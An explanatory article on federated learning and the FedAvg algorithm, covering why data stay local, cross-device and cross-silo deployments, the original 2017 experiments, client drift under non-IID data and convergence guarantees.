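# Federated averaging with unlike local data, failing clients and sybil attackers

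## What federated learning is and why the data stay where they are

Federated learning is a way of training one machine-learning model on data that many parties hold, without gathering those data in one place. Each party trains the model on its own data and sends only the result to a coordinating computer, which combines the results into a better shared model. The name dates from 2016, when researchers at Google proposed the method for mobile phones. They chose it because "a loose federation of participating devices" does the learning (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2017, *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*). Hospitals, banks and drug companies have since taken an interest.

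In federated learning, participants called clients, such as phones or hospitals, each hold their own data. In each round of training, a coordinating server sends the current shared model, called the global model, to the clients, they train it locally on their own data, and the server combines the results. A client's update is the difference between its trained model and the global model it received. In the standard algorithm, federated averaging (FedAvg), the server averages the clients' models, weighted by how much data each client has, to get the new global model.

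Two examples give an idea of the range. In one, a company wants a better keyboard for its phones. The keyboard's model predicts the next word from the words before it, and the best training data is what people type, which is stored on millions of phones. Public text is a poor substitute because people write chat messages quite differently from Wikipedia articles. Typed text also needs no labelling by hand, since the next word a person types is the correct answer.

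In the other, ten hospitals want a model that estimates a patient's risk of dying. According to the systematic review *Federated Learning-Based Model for Predicting Mortality*, doctors can use such estimates to plan treatment and allocate staff and equipment. But a single hospital may have seen too few patients to train a good model alone. The ten hospitals are hypothetical, but Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho (2025) studied a similar real case in *Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction in a multicentric sample*, using records of 17,022 patients from 21 Brazilian hospitals.

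The smallest of the 21 hospitals had 86 patients. With a small neural network trained by FedAvg, its AUC was 0.35 higher than with the model it could train alone. (AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.) The size of that gain is uncertain, since the test set was a fifth of the data, or about 17 patients, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.06 to 0.62. The network's average gain across all the hospitals was 0.06. One hospital lost 0.09, and the two largest did slightly better on their own. The case for joining is therefore strongest for hospitals with little data.

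### Models, losses and gradients

A model can be treated as a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how it turns an input into a prediction. The Brazilian network takes 22 inputs, such as age, heart rate and platelet count, and has roughly 700 parameters, calculated from its layers. Google's recent keyboard models have up to 10 million. The list is a vector, w, and vectors of the same length can be added, subtracted and averaged entry by entry. These operations are enough for a server to combine models from different clients.

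Training means finding a w that predicts well. The loss on one example is a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. For the keyboard, it is large when the model gave a low probability to the word the person typed next. The overall loss F(w) is the average loss over all the training examples, and training adjusts w to make F(w) small.

The gradient, ∇F(w), is a vector as long as w. Each entry is the rate at which the loss rises as the corresponding parameter rises. A small step against the gradient therefore lowers the loss:

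w ← w − η∇F(w)

where η is the step size. Take a model with a single parameter and the loss F(w) = (w − 3)². Its gradient is 2(w − 3), which at w = 1 equals −4. With η = 0.1 the step leads to w = 1.4, and the loss falls from 4 to 2.56. More steps bring w closer and closer to 3, the optimum.

A full gradient over millions of examples takes a lot of computation, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses a small random batch of examples for each step instead. The batch's gradient is noisy but right on average, provided that the batch is a random sample of the whole dataset. A batch drawn on a phone that holds only its owner's messages cannot be such a sample.

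### Why nobody pools the data

The main reason not to copy all the data to one data centre and run SGD there is that the data are sensitive. What people type includes passwords and private messages, and removing names does not fully protect them, because someone can identify people again by matching the dataset against other data. The volume of data is another reason. McMahan and colleagues assumed that a phone could upload at 1 megabyte per second at best, and a user's photos can easily take up more space than the model.

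The law is another reason to leave data where they are. Under Article 5 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016), an organisation must collect personal data for specified purposes and may not then use them in ways incompatible with those purposes (purpose limitation). The data must also be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" (data minimisation). *Privacy-Preserving Transformers* (2025) describes language models for Microsoft's SwiftKey keyboard. Because of privacy rules such as the GDPR, the developers had only typing data from 2018 or earlier until they turned to differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much a model can depend on any one person's data.

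The GDPR treats medical records as a special category of data with stricter conditions, and hospitals add their own rules about which data may leave the premises. The GDPR and HIPAA, the American law on health data, are a large part of why organisations consider federated learning, according to *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice* (Kuo, Yadav and Smith, 2025).

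In 2017, McMahan and colleagues called their method a direct application of data minimisation, a principle they took from a 2012 White House report on consumer privacy. The server needs only an update made to improve the current model, and it can discard the update after use. An update can never contain more information than the data it came from, and will generally contain much less.

The raw data stay with the client, so there is no central store of them to steal. But an update can still reveal something about the data behind it, and the European Union (2025) warns in its *TechDispatch on Federated Learning* against assuming that updates or finished models are anonymous. Data-protection law also still applies to the training on each device. Because nobody outside can look at the data, it is hard to check their quality, or even whether they are real.

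### Assumptions that no longer hold

Engineers trained models across many machines long before 2016, but they did it inside data centres, where one operator owns everything. The operator knows which machines it has, can shuffle the data so that each one gets a representative sample, can replace any that break, and can trust the rest to run the program it gave them. Federated learning weakens all of these assumptions, and most extensions of FedAvg try to work without at least one of them.

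Data are IID, short for independent and identically distributed, when every example is a separate random draw from the same source. If someone shuffled all the examples and dealt them out to the clients, each client would hold a small random sample of the whole, and Fᵢ(w), the average loss on client i's own data, would equal F(w) on average. But in federated learning, a phone holds what one person typed and a hospital holds the records of its own patients, so the local datasets are non-IID, and Fᵢ may be an arbitrarily poor approximation of F.

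Data can be unlike in several ways, which Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, set out with everyday examples:

- The inputs differ. Two people write the same word with a different slant and stroke width.
- The answers occur in different proportions. Kangaroos turn up in photos from Australia or from zoos, and some groups of users favour emoji that others never touch.
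- The same answer goes with different inputs. A parked car in winter is covered in snow in some parts of the United States and not in others.
- The same input calls for different answers. After the same few words, two people may well type different next words.
- The amounts differ, as with the Brazilian hospital that had 86 patients.

Real datasets probably mix all of these. The fourth kind is the most difficult for a shared model, because no single prediction can be right for both people. With the other kinds, a correct shared model may exist, even if it is hard to find.

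Failures of reliability, trust and identity are more familiar and have standard names in computer science. A crash fault occurs when a client stops responding, for example because the phone's battery runs low or its owner leaves the wi-fi. A Byzantine fault occurs when a client may send anything, whether because of a software bug or because someone wants to damage the model. Byzantine clients are harder to deal with because a false update can be made to look like an honest one. A sybil is one of several identities controlled by a single adversary. Sybils usually behave as Byzantine clients, but they undermine defences that rely on honest clients being in the majority. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* showed that without a central authority to vouch for identities, such attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions.

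### Many phones or a few institutions

How badly each assumption fails depends on who the clients are. Federated learning is called "cross-device" when the clients are many phones and "cross-silo" when they are a few institutions, each with its own closed store of data, or silo. The contrasts below follow Avent and colleagues.

| | Data centre | Few institutions | Many phones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of clients | 1 to 1,000 | 2 to 100 | up to 10 billion |
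| Data | operator can shuffle and rebalance them | stay with each institution | stay on each phone |
| Availability | almost always | almost always | a fraction at any time, often varying with the hour |
| Identity | known | known | no client identifiers |
| Participation | can be every round | can be every round | probably once per model |
| Failures | relatively few | relatively few | 5% or more of the clients in a round |

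The ten hospitals thus share several advantages of a data centre. They know one another, their computers stay on, and the same ten can take part in every round. Their data are still non-IID, however, and a hospital with a faulty or hostile system could do harm in every round. A single hostile phone might take part in one round or none, so an attacker in that setting would want a great many phones, real or fake. Phones also join only when they are idle, charging and on wi-fi, so the clients available at a given hour are not a fair sample of all users.

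Wichmann and colleagues assumed that all their hospitals and the server were honest. That assumption is reasonable for a research network, but less obviously so for banks or drug companies, which may be competitors.

### Current deployments

The Cancer AI Alliance, which links four American cancer centres, is a recent example of the few-institutions setting. One member, Fred Hutch (2026), describes its project to build a model that identifies patients whose bone metastases (cancer that has spread to the bones) need early radiation. Its researchers choose a model using their own data and send it to the other centres. Each centre trains it behind its own firewall on about 70% of its records, with the patients' identities removed, and returns the weights, which a central location merges into an updated model. The remaining 30% are used for testing. In March 2026 the alliance was still trying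 out the platform on eight pilot projects. Dana-Farber, another member, announced it as the first scalable platform of its kind for cancer research.

Kuo and colleagues interviewed 21 people with experience of federated learning systems between May and September 2025 and found that adoption was still limited. Few interviewees named communication overhead as a major problem, although much of the research is about reducing it. They talked about trust between the parties, contracts and legal requirements.

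The method is much further along on phones. Google has used it on Android for next-word prediction, emoji suggestions and suggested replies. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for Gboard, Google's keyboard. One Japanese language model took 3,000 rounds over 38 days, with 6,500 phones in each round. About 35.5 million phones were available at some point, but only 8.5 million contributed. Another 20.5 million never received any work from the server, and 6.5 million received work but never finished it.

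Partly for this reason, Google has built a replacement in which the training data no longer stay on the phone. Phones encrypt the data and upload them, and only trusted execution environments can decrypt them. These are secured processors that hide their memory even from the company running them, and they run only programs that Google has listed beforehand in a public log. For a Japanese model, the system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and trained on all of them.

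Raw data leave the phone under this arrangement, though only in encrypted form. In 2019 Avent and colleagues had defined federated learning as requiring each client's raw data to stay in local storage. Google researchers proposed a new definition in 2024, based on clients' control over their data and over the programs allowed to use them. Users must now trust the secured hardware, and Daly and colleagues acknowledge that its current generation has known weaknesses. The cancer centres still use the older arrangement, in which the data stay in place and the weights travel. McMahan's group designed FedAvg for that arrangement.

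## The federated averaging algorithm and its first tests

FedAvg looks for one model that does well on all the clients' data together. Suppose that N clients take part in the training, that client i holds mᵢ examples, and that m is the total number of examples. The overall loss is then a weighted sum of the clients' own average losses:

F(w) = Σᵢ (mᵢ/m) Fᵢ(w)

where Σᵢ means adding up over all N clients. A data centre that held all the examples would minimise the same F. Every example counts equally, so a client counts in proportion to its data. The smallest of the Brazilian hospitals has a weight of only about 0.5%, so a model can have a low overall loss while serving that hospital badly. Other weights are possible. The definition in *On Large-Cohort Training for Federated Learning* (2021) allows any that are not negative, though data size is a common choice.

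### One round

A round of FedAvg has four steps:

1. The server picks n of the N clients at random and sends them the current global model, wₜ.
2. Each chosen client splits its examples into batches of size B and goes through all of them E times. For every batch b it takes one SGD step, w ← w − η∇ℓ(w; b), where ℓ(w; b) is the average loss on that batch.
3. The client returns the model it has arrived at, wᵢ, along with its number of examples, mᵢ.
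4. The server averages the returned models, wₜ₊₁ = Σᵢ (mᵢ/mₜ) wᵢ. Here the sum runs over the chosen clients only, and mₜ is the number of examples they hold between them.

An epoch is one pass through the local data, so a client that trains for E epochs on mᵢ examples in batches of B takes K = E·mᵢ/B local steps per round. With five epochs, 600 examples and batches of 10, the client takes 300 steps between messages to the server.

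The divisor in the last step is easy to get wrong. Early versions of the paper summed over all N clients, which McMahan and colleagues later corrected in an erratum. If 10 of 100 equally large clients report and each has a weight of 1/100, the weights add up to 0.1, so the server would shrink every parameter to about a tenth of its proper size.

The server can also work with updates instead of models. Writing Δᵢ = wᵢ − wₜ for client i's update, and using the fact that the weights add up to 1, the average becomes

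wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + Σᵢ (mᵢ/mₜ) Δᵢ

*Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019), which describes Google's system for phones, gives the algorithm in a form where each phone multiplies its update by its weight, and the server adds up the results and divides by the total weight. Updates are easier to compress than whole models, and the server needs only the sums. FedAvg adds the full average update to the model, which *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) treats as the special case where the server step size is 1.

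### From one local step to many

If each client takes a single step and uses its whole dataset as the batch, FedAvg is ordinary gradient descent. Client i returns wₜ − η∇Fᵢ(wₜ), and when all N clients take part, the average is

Σᵢ (mᵢ/m) (wₜ − η∇Fᵢ(wₜ)) = wₜ − η∇F(wₜ)

This is exactly the step that a data centre would take with the pooled data, because every client computes its gradient at the same point, wₜ. McMahan and colleagues called this one-step version FedSGD and used it as their baseline. With only n clients in a round, the gradient comes from those clients' data alone, so the step is noisy. After the first local step, the clients are at different points, and the average of their models after further steps is no longer a gradient step on F.

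A small example shows how extra local steps can save rounds. Take a model with one parameter, w, and two clients. The first client has 300 examples and the loss (w − 3)², and the second has 100 examples and the loss (w − 7)². Their weights are 0.75 and 0.25, and the overall loss is lowest at w = 4. Starting from w = 1 with η = 0.1, one local step takes the first client to 1.4 and the second to 2.2, and the server's weighted average is 1.6. If each client instead takes five local steps, they reach 2.34 and 5.03, and the average is 3.02, which FedSGD would need five rounds to reach.

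The two routes agree exactly here only because both losses have the same curvature. When the losses have different shapes, repeated local steps can pull the average away from the optimum, an effect called client drift.

The saving matters because each round is slow. One of the networks in the 2017 experiments has 1,663,370 parameters. At four bytes each, they take up 6.7 megabytes, which takes about seven seconds to upload at 1 megabyte per second. Another pass through a few hundred small images uses the phone's processor but none of its bandwidth, so FedAvg does more computation on the phone to reduce communication.

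Averaging locally trained networks had some precedent. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) credits the method to Povey and colleagues (2015) and Moritz and colleagues (2016) as well as to McMahan's group. It describes FedAvg as gradient descent with data sampling, client sampling and local training added. It also calls FedAvg "arguably the most popular method" for the standard federated problem, nearly a decade after its introduction.

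### Why averaging neural networks can work

When the loss is convex (bowl-shaped), an averaged model's loss is never higher than the average of the separate models' losses. This is not guaranteed for neural networks, and averaging two good networks can produce a useless one.

A small network with two hidden units can compute the absolute value of its input x. The first unit multiplies x by 1 and the second multiplies it by −1. Each unit passes on a positive result and replaces a negative one with zero, and the output is the sum of the two. Swapping the units, so that the first multiplies by −1 and the second by 1, doesn't change the output. But if a server averages the original and swapped networks entry by entry, both multipliers become 0, and the output is 0 for every x.

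The problem is much greater in larger networks. Wang, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020) explain in *Federated Learning with Matched Averaging* that the L units of a hidden layer can be ordered in L! ways without changing the network's function. For 200 units, L! has 375 digits. Two networks that start from different random parameters will almost certainly put similar units in different places, so averaging them mixes unrelated units. Rescaling adds to the mismatch. In networks built from units like those above, doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it leaves the output unchanged, according to *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026).

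McMahan and colleagues tested whether a common starting point avoids the problem. They used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, and a network with two hidden layers of 200 units each. They trained two copies of the network on separate random samples of 600 images for 20 epochs, about when such a model begins to overfit its sample. They then mixed the two models in 50 different proportions and measured the loss of each mixture on the full training set. The mixtures in between were much worse than either model if the copies had started from different random parameters. When the copies had started from the same parameters, the half-and-half average had a significantly lower loss than the better of the two. FedAvg sends every client in a round the same wₜ, so their local models always start from the same parameters.

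Later work found that a common start is not always enough. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, trained pairs of networks from identical starting parameters, with the training images in a different random order for each copy. For a small MNIST network, mixing the two copies' parameters raised the error by less than a percentage point. For larger image classifiers, it raised the error to the level of random guessing. Those networks could be averaged safely only if the copies shared the first part of their training, which was 3% for ResNet-20 and 20% for the larger ResNet-50. The 2017 test used the sort of small network for which a shared random start is enough.

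This is less of a problem for FedAvg, because Frankle and colleagues trained their copies to the end before mixing them, whereas FedAvg averages the models after every round. Their result still suggests that the first rounds are the riskiest. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, found that changing a single weight early in training can send two otherwise identical runs to different solutions. Networks pre-trained on another task were orders of magnitude more stable. *Where to Begin?* (2022) reports federated experiments at Meta in which starting from a pre-trained model also shortened training and reduced the effect of differences between the clients' data.

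Using a wider network also helps. In *Widening the Network Mitigates the Impact of Data Heterogeneity on FedAvg* (2025), a network 512 units wide behaved almost like a linear model throughout federated training on non-IID digits, while one 16 units wide did not. In a model that is linear in its parameters, averaging the parameters is the same as averaging the predictions, so units cannot cancel each other out.

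### The MNIST experiments

For the main tests, McMahan and colleagues simulated 100 clients with 600 MNIST images each. In the IID version, they shuffled the images before distributing them. In the non-IID version, they sorted the images by digit, divided them into 200 blocks of 300, and gave each client two blocks, so most clients had only two of the ten digits. They called this split "pathological" and meant it as a stress test.

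Ten clients took part in each round. The results below give the number of rounds that the network with 1.66 million parameters needed to reach 99% accuracy on test images. McMahan and colleagues typically tried 11 to 13 step sizes for each setting and reported the result from the best one.

| Method | Epochs E | Batch size B | Local steps K | Rounds, IID | Rounds, non-IID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
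| FedSGD | 1 | 600 | 1 | 626 | 483 |
| FedAvg | 5 | 600 | 5 | 179 | 1,000 |
| FedAvg | 1 | 50 | 12 | 65 | 600 |
| FedAvg | 20 | 600 | 20 | 234 | 672 |
| FedAvg | 1 | 10 | 60 | 34 | 350 |
| FedAvg | 5 | 50 | 60 | 29 | 334 |
| FedAvg | 20 | 50 | 240 | 32 | 426 |
| FedAvg | 5 | 10 | 300 | 20 | 229 |
| FedAvg | 20 | 10 | 1,200 | 18 | 173 |

On IID data, every FedAvg setting beat FedSGD, and the best needed 18 rounds instead of 626, a 35-fold reduction. On the two-digit split, the best setting needed 173 rounds instead of 483, a 2.8-fold reduction, but three settings with 5 to 20 local steps took between 600 and 1,000 rounds, more than FedSGD.

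The most informative comparison is between FedSGD and FedAvg with one epoch and batches of 10. With either algorithm, a client goes through its 600 images once per round, so the computation and communication per round are about equal. The only difference is that FedAvg updates the model after every 10 images. On IID data, this alone reduced the rounds from 626 to 34. Increasing the epochs to 20 reduced the rounds further, to 18, but a client chosen in every round would have made 360 passes over its images instead of 34. That is roughly ten times the computation for half the communication, which may or may not be worthwhile on a phone. On the non-IID data, updating after every 10 images helped much less, reducing the rounds from 483 to 350.

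Small differences in the table mean little, because another table in the paper includes some of the same settings and reports different numbers. With five epochs and batches of 10, it gives 18 and 206 rounds where the table above has 20 and 229. With five epochs and full batches on IID data, it gives 339 instead of 179. A 35-fold reduction in rounds is far larger than these discrepancies, but the difference between 600 rounds and FedSGD's 483 may not be. However, the setting that took 1,000 rounds was also slow in the other table, at 1,100.

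Averaging over more clients helped mainly when their data were unlike. With five epochs and batches of 10, going from 10 clients per round to all 100 cut the number of rounds needed from 206 to 97 on non-IID data, but only from 18 to 16 on IID data. One likely reason is that ten clients with two blocks each hold about nine of the ten digits on average, so many rounds had no examples of at least one digit.

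FedAvg also produced a slightly more accurate model. On IID data, FedSGD reached 99.22% accuracy after 1,200 rounds and had not improved by round 6,000, while FedAvg reached 99.44% after 300 rounds. McMahan and colleagues guessed that averaging reduces overfitting, much as dropout does by switching off random units during training.

### Shakespeare and other text

The second dataset had a more natural split. McMahan and colleagues took the complete works of Shakespeare and treated each speaking role with at least two lines as a client, which gave 1,146 clients. The model processed a line one character at a time and predicted the next character. They used the first 80% of each role's lines for training and the rest for testing. For comparison, they made an IID version with the same number of clients and the same amount of text for each.

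With five epochs and batches of 10, FedAvg reached 54% accuracy in 41 rounds on the split by role, where FedSGD needed 3,906, a 95-fold reduction. On the IID version, FedAvg needed 192 rounds and FedSGD 2,488, a 13-fold reduction. Local training therefore helped more on the non-IID data here, the reverse of the MNIST result.

McMahan and colleagues suspected that the large roles were responsible. A leading character has many lines, so it takes many local steps in each round, and the result gets a large weight in the average. The experiment cannot confirm this, because the two versions differ both in whose lines each client holds and in how much text it has. The way the clients' data differ probably matters too. Hamlet and a gravedigger use different words, but they share most of their spelling and grammar, so training on one role teaches the model a good deal about the others. But a client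 with only threes and sevens can lower its own loss by never predicting any other digit. Both cases are called "non-IID", so the label alone does not predict how well FedAvg will do.

Two further tests were larger. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, 100 clients with IID data reached 85% accuracy in 2,000 rounds. Ordinary SGD with batches of 100 images took 99,000 steps to reach the same accuracy, and each step would need a round of communication in a federated setting. The best systems of the time scored 96.5%, but McMahan and colleagues chose a simple network because they wanted to compare training methods.

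In the other test, which was closest to the intended use, McMahan and colleagues trained a next-word model on 10 million public posts from a social network. Each of the more than 500,000 authors was a client, and 200 clients took part in each round. FedAvg reached 10.5% accuracy in 35 rounds, while FedSGD took 820. The test posts came from authors who had not taken part in the training, so the gain carried over to new users. Because training took so much computation, McMahan and colleagues tried fewer settings than on the small datasets.

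All of these tests were simulations that left out clients that stop responding or send corrupted updates. The server averaged whatever models the clients returned and relied on each client's own count of its examples. Because the simulated clients were honest, there was no reason to question the models or the counts.

### How much local training is too much

McMahan and colleagues also asked what happens when clients train for a very long time between rounds. On a convex problem, a client that trained until it converged would reach its own optimum wherever it started. The server would then compute the same average in every round, so rounds after the first would achieve nothing.

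They saw signs of this on the Shakespeare data, where training with very many local epochs could level off or diverge. The MNIST network showed no significant slowdown, and the large next-word model did slightly better with one epoch than with five. They suggested reducing the amount of local work during training, just as engineers often reduce the step size, but they had no rule for choosing E in advance.

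The theory is less favourable to local steps than the experiments are. In *Local SGD and Federated Averaging Through the Lens of Time Complexity*, Fradin, Richtárik and Tyurin (2025) counted total time, assuming a fixed time for each gradient and another for each exchange. They compared local steps with two simpler methods. In one, each client computes K gradients at the same point and the server combines them into a single large step, much as in FedSGD. In the other, one machine trains alone and never communicates. For convex losses and IID data, they proved that standard local training's worst-case time is never shorter than that of the faster of these two methods, and can be far longer. They traced the problem to the plain average, which makes the combined step too short. A larger server step size fixes it.

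The drop from 626 rounds to 34 on MNIST is consistent with this worst-case result, which covers every loss function that meets certain conditions. Real training problems can be much easier than the worst of these. But the 2017 savings were measured on particular networks and datasets, and there is no general guarantee that they will occur on others.

The same trade-off has since reappeared in training large language models. DiLoCo, a method derived from FedAvg, trains copies of a model on separate groups of processors and combines them only after hundreds of local steps. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) reports that extensions of DiLoCo have worked for models of up to 10 billion parameters and reduced communication by up to 500 times. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) explains that more local steps make the combined model worse because the copies move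 further apart before the server averages them.

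## Why differing local data pull the average off target

Copies of a model move apart during local training even when their data are alike. When the data differ, each copy also moves toward a different model, the one that best fits its own data. The average of those models need not be the one that best fits the pooled data, and how far off it is depends on how the data differ.

### Four kinds of difference

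In statistical terms, client i draws its examples from a distribution Pᵢ(x, y), where x is the input and y is the label, or correct answer. The differences described earlier fall under four technical names:

- Label skew: the proportions of the labels, Pᵢ(y), differ, as with the kangaroos.
- Feature skew: the inputs differ, either overall, Pᵢ(x), or within one label, Pᵢ(x | y), as with the snow-covered cars.
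- Concept shift: the relation between input and label, Pᵢ(y | x), differs, as with people's next words.
- Quantity skew: the amounts of data, mᵢ, differ.

No single model can suit every client under concept shift, but one can under pure feature skew if it is flexible enough to handle every client's inputs. Label skew is an intermediate case, because the best guess for an ambiguous input depends on how common each label is in a client's data. Quantity skew does not change the right answer from client to client, but in FedAvg a client with more data takes more local steps, which can pull the average off target.

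### How experiments simulate label skew

Most experiments start with an ordinary dataset and divide it unevenly among simulated clients, as in McMahan's two-digits-per-client split. The usual method today is the Dirichlet split, which *FedAgain* (2026), a study of kidney-stone images, credits to Hsu and colleagues (2019). For each class, the experimenter draws N fractions that add up to 1 from a Dirichlet distribution and gives client i the i-th fraction of that class's examples. The distribution has one setting here, the concentration α. A large α makes the fractions nearly equal, and a small α gives most of the class to a few clients.

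With ten clients, each client gets 10% of every class on average. The formula for the distribution gives that share a standard deviation of 3 percentage points at α = 10, 12 at α = 0.5 and 21 at α = 0.1. The survey *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (2026) describes α values from 0.1 to 0.5 as generally producing clients with highly skewed data.

The same α does not always mean the same split. Dividing each class separately, as above, also gives the clients different totals, so it mixes label skew with quantity skew. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) instead gives each of 16 clients 3,125 images and varies only the mix of classes. *Local Performance vs. Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2025) tests label skew and quantity skew separately and together.

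A Dirichlet split also leaves out feature skew, because each client's examples of a class are a random sample of that class. In a natural split, each client is a person or institution that produced the data, and the data differ in several ways at once. *Automating aggregation strategy selection in federated learning* (2026) uses retinal images with one clinic or hospital per client, so the cameras, patients and clinical protocols all vary. A Dirichlet split of the same images would give every client pictures from every camera. The review *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026) therefore recommends using natural splits wherever possible and adding a Dirichlet split, with its α clearly stated, as a further test.

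### Two clients with different optima

A model with one parameter is enough to show how the average goes wrong. Suppose that two clients have equal weight and the losses

F₁(w) = ½w² and F₂(w) = (3/2)(w − 4)²

The first client's loss, F₁, has its minimum at w = 0 and a curvature (the rate at which the gradient changes) of 1. The second client's loss, F₂, has its minimum at w = 4 and a curvature of 3. The overall loss, F(w) = ½F₁(w) + ½F₂(w), has gradient 2w − 6, so its minimum is at w = 3. This is closer to the second client's optimum because that client's loss rises more steeply.

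If both clients start at the optimum, 3, with a step size of η = 0.1, one local step takes the first client to 2.7 and the second to 3.3. The average is still 3 because the two updates cancel. The second updates don't cancel, because the first client's gradient has shrunk in size from 3 to 2.7, while the second's has shrunk from 3 to 2.1. After ten steps, the first client is at 1.05 and the second at 3.97, so one round of FedAvg has moved the model from the optimum to their average, 2.51. The next two rounds take it to 2.42 and 2.40, and it settles at 2.39.

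The resting point has an exact formula. Each local step multiplies a client's distance from its own optimum by 1 − ηaᵢ, where aᵢ is its curvature. In K steps the client therefore covers a fraction

sᵢ = 1 − (1 − ηaᵢ)ᴷ

of the way to its optimum. Starting from w, the server's average is w + ½s₁(0 − w) + ½s₂(4 − w). The model stops changing when the last two terms add up to zero, which gives

w = 4s₂ / (s₁ + s₂)

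This is an average of the two clients' optima, 0 and 4, each weighted by the fraction of the distance to it that its client covers in a round.

| Local steps K | s₁ | s₂ | FedAvg settles at | Overall loss there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 2.91 | 3.01 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.83 | 2.68 | 3.10 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.97 | 2.39 | 3.37 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 2.13 | 3.76 |
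| 50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 2.01 | 3.99 |

With one step, the fractions are in the ratio 1 to 3, like the curvatures, and the result is correct. With many steps, both clients reach their own optima, both fractions approach 1, and FedAvg returns the plain average, 2, which doesn't reflect whose loss is steeper. *SCAFFOLD* (Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues, 2020) calls the movement of clients towards their own optima "client drift". *The Limits and Potentials of Local SGD for Distributed Heterogeneous Learning* (Patel, Glasgow and colleagues, 2024) derives the same formula for any number of clients and parameters, with matrices in place of the curvatures.

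If the curvatures are equal, s₁ = s₂ for every K, and the fractions cancel. FedAvg then settles at the average of the optima, which in that case is also the global optimum. The two-client example in the last section showed no bias because both losses had the same curvature.

Quantity skew can pull the average off target even in that case. Suppose that both curvatures are 1 but the second client has three times as much data, so that its weight is 0.75 and the optimum is again 3. With one epoch and equal batches, it also takes three local steps for each one the first client takes. FedAvg then settles at 3.56, because the second client's extra data increase both its weight and its number of steps.

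Smaller local steps reduce the bias. With K = 10 and η = 0.01, the original example settles at 2.93 instead of 2.39. Convergence is slower, however, because each round removes only 18% of the remaining distance to the resting point, compared with 81% before. A larger server step size can recover much of that speed without moving the resting point, because it only multiplies the average update, which is zero there. Karimireddy and colleagues combined small local steps with a large server step to improve on earlier guarantees for FedAvg.

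### What the convergence proofs guarantee

Real losses have millions of parameters and noisy gradients, so convergence proofs replace exact formulas with bounds. Li, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence of FedAvg on Non-IID Data*, gave the first convergence rate for FedAvg that assumed neither IID data nor the participation of every client in every round. The version below is for full participation. It requires the curvature of each client's loss to stay between two positive limits, μ and L, and the average squared size of the gradients to stay below G². If the step size shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t counts the local steps, the expected error after T steps satisfies

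F(w_T) − F* ≤ κ/(γ + T − 1) · [2C/μ + (μγ/2)‖w₁ − w*‖²]

where

C = Σᵢ pᵢ²σᵢ² + 6LΓ + 8(K − 1)²G²

Here w* is the global optimum, F* is the loss there, pᵢ is client i's weight, and σᵢ² is the variance of its gradients. We also set κ = L/μ and let γ be the larger of 8κ and K. The bound falls at a rate of O(1/T). The first term in C comes from the random batches, the second from differences between the clients, and the third from letting them train for K steps without contact.

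The heterogeneity term is

Γ = F* − Σᵢ pᵢFᵢ*

where Fᵢ* is the lowest loss that client i could reach alone. Γ is thus the average cost to the clients of sharing one model. In the example above, each client can reach zero loss alone and the best shared model has a loss of 3, so Γ = 3. The example in the last section, with losses (w − 3)² and (w − 7)² and weights of 0.75 and 0.25, also has Γ = 3, yet FedAvg found its optimum exactly. A large Γ therefore shows that the clients disagree, but it does not show that averaging will go wrong.

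The number of rounds is T/K, and the bound implies that it first falls and then rises as the number of local steps, K, grows. Clients communicate more than they need to when K is too small, but when it is too large they approach their own optima and the server averages those. Li and colleagues saw this pattern with logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, when the clients had very unequal amounts of data. They did not see it on a balanced split of MNIST with two digits per client, and could not explain why.

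They also proved that the step size has to shrink. On a regression problem they constructed, FedAvg with K > 1, full gradients and any small fixed η settles at a distance of order η(K − 1) from the optimum. In the two-client example, the error is about 0.75η(K − 1) when η(K − 1) is small. Ordinary gradient descent has no such error and can keep its step size fixed. Shrinking the step size removes the error but slows training, which undoes some of the reduction in communication that local steps were meant to provide.

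Karimireddy and colleagues ruled out noise and missing clients as the explanation. They constructed losses for which FedAvg, with at least two local steps, exact gradients and every client present in every round, still has an error of at least order

ζ²/(μR²)

after R rounds. Here ζ² is a limit, at every w, on the average squared distance between a client's gradient and the overall gradient. K does not appear in the expression, so extra local steps cannot push the error below it. Cutting the error by a factor of 100 would take about ten times as many rounds. Gradient descent on the same kind of problem multiplies its error by a constant factor below 1 in every round, which is eventually much faster.

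Woodworth, Patel and Srebro (2020), in *Minibatch vs Local SGD for Heterogeneous Distributed Learning*, pointed out that this lower bound holds only for the original algorithm, in which the server step size is 1. Using tiny local steps and a large server step makes it a different algorithm, in which the clients hardly move before they report and so cannot drift far.

### The comparison with minibatch SGD

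That different algorithm is minibatch SGD, the method mentioned earlier in which the server combines each client's K gradients into one large step. A client does as much computation per round as in FedAvg and sends a message of the same size. For convex losses, the error after R rounds is at most of order

LD²/R + σD/√(NKR)

where D is the distance from the starting point to the optimum and σ measures the noise in the gradients. Nothing in this expression depends on how the clients differ. All the gradients come from the same point, so their average is right in expectation however unlike the data are.

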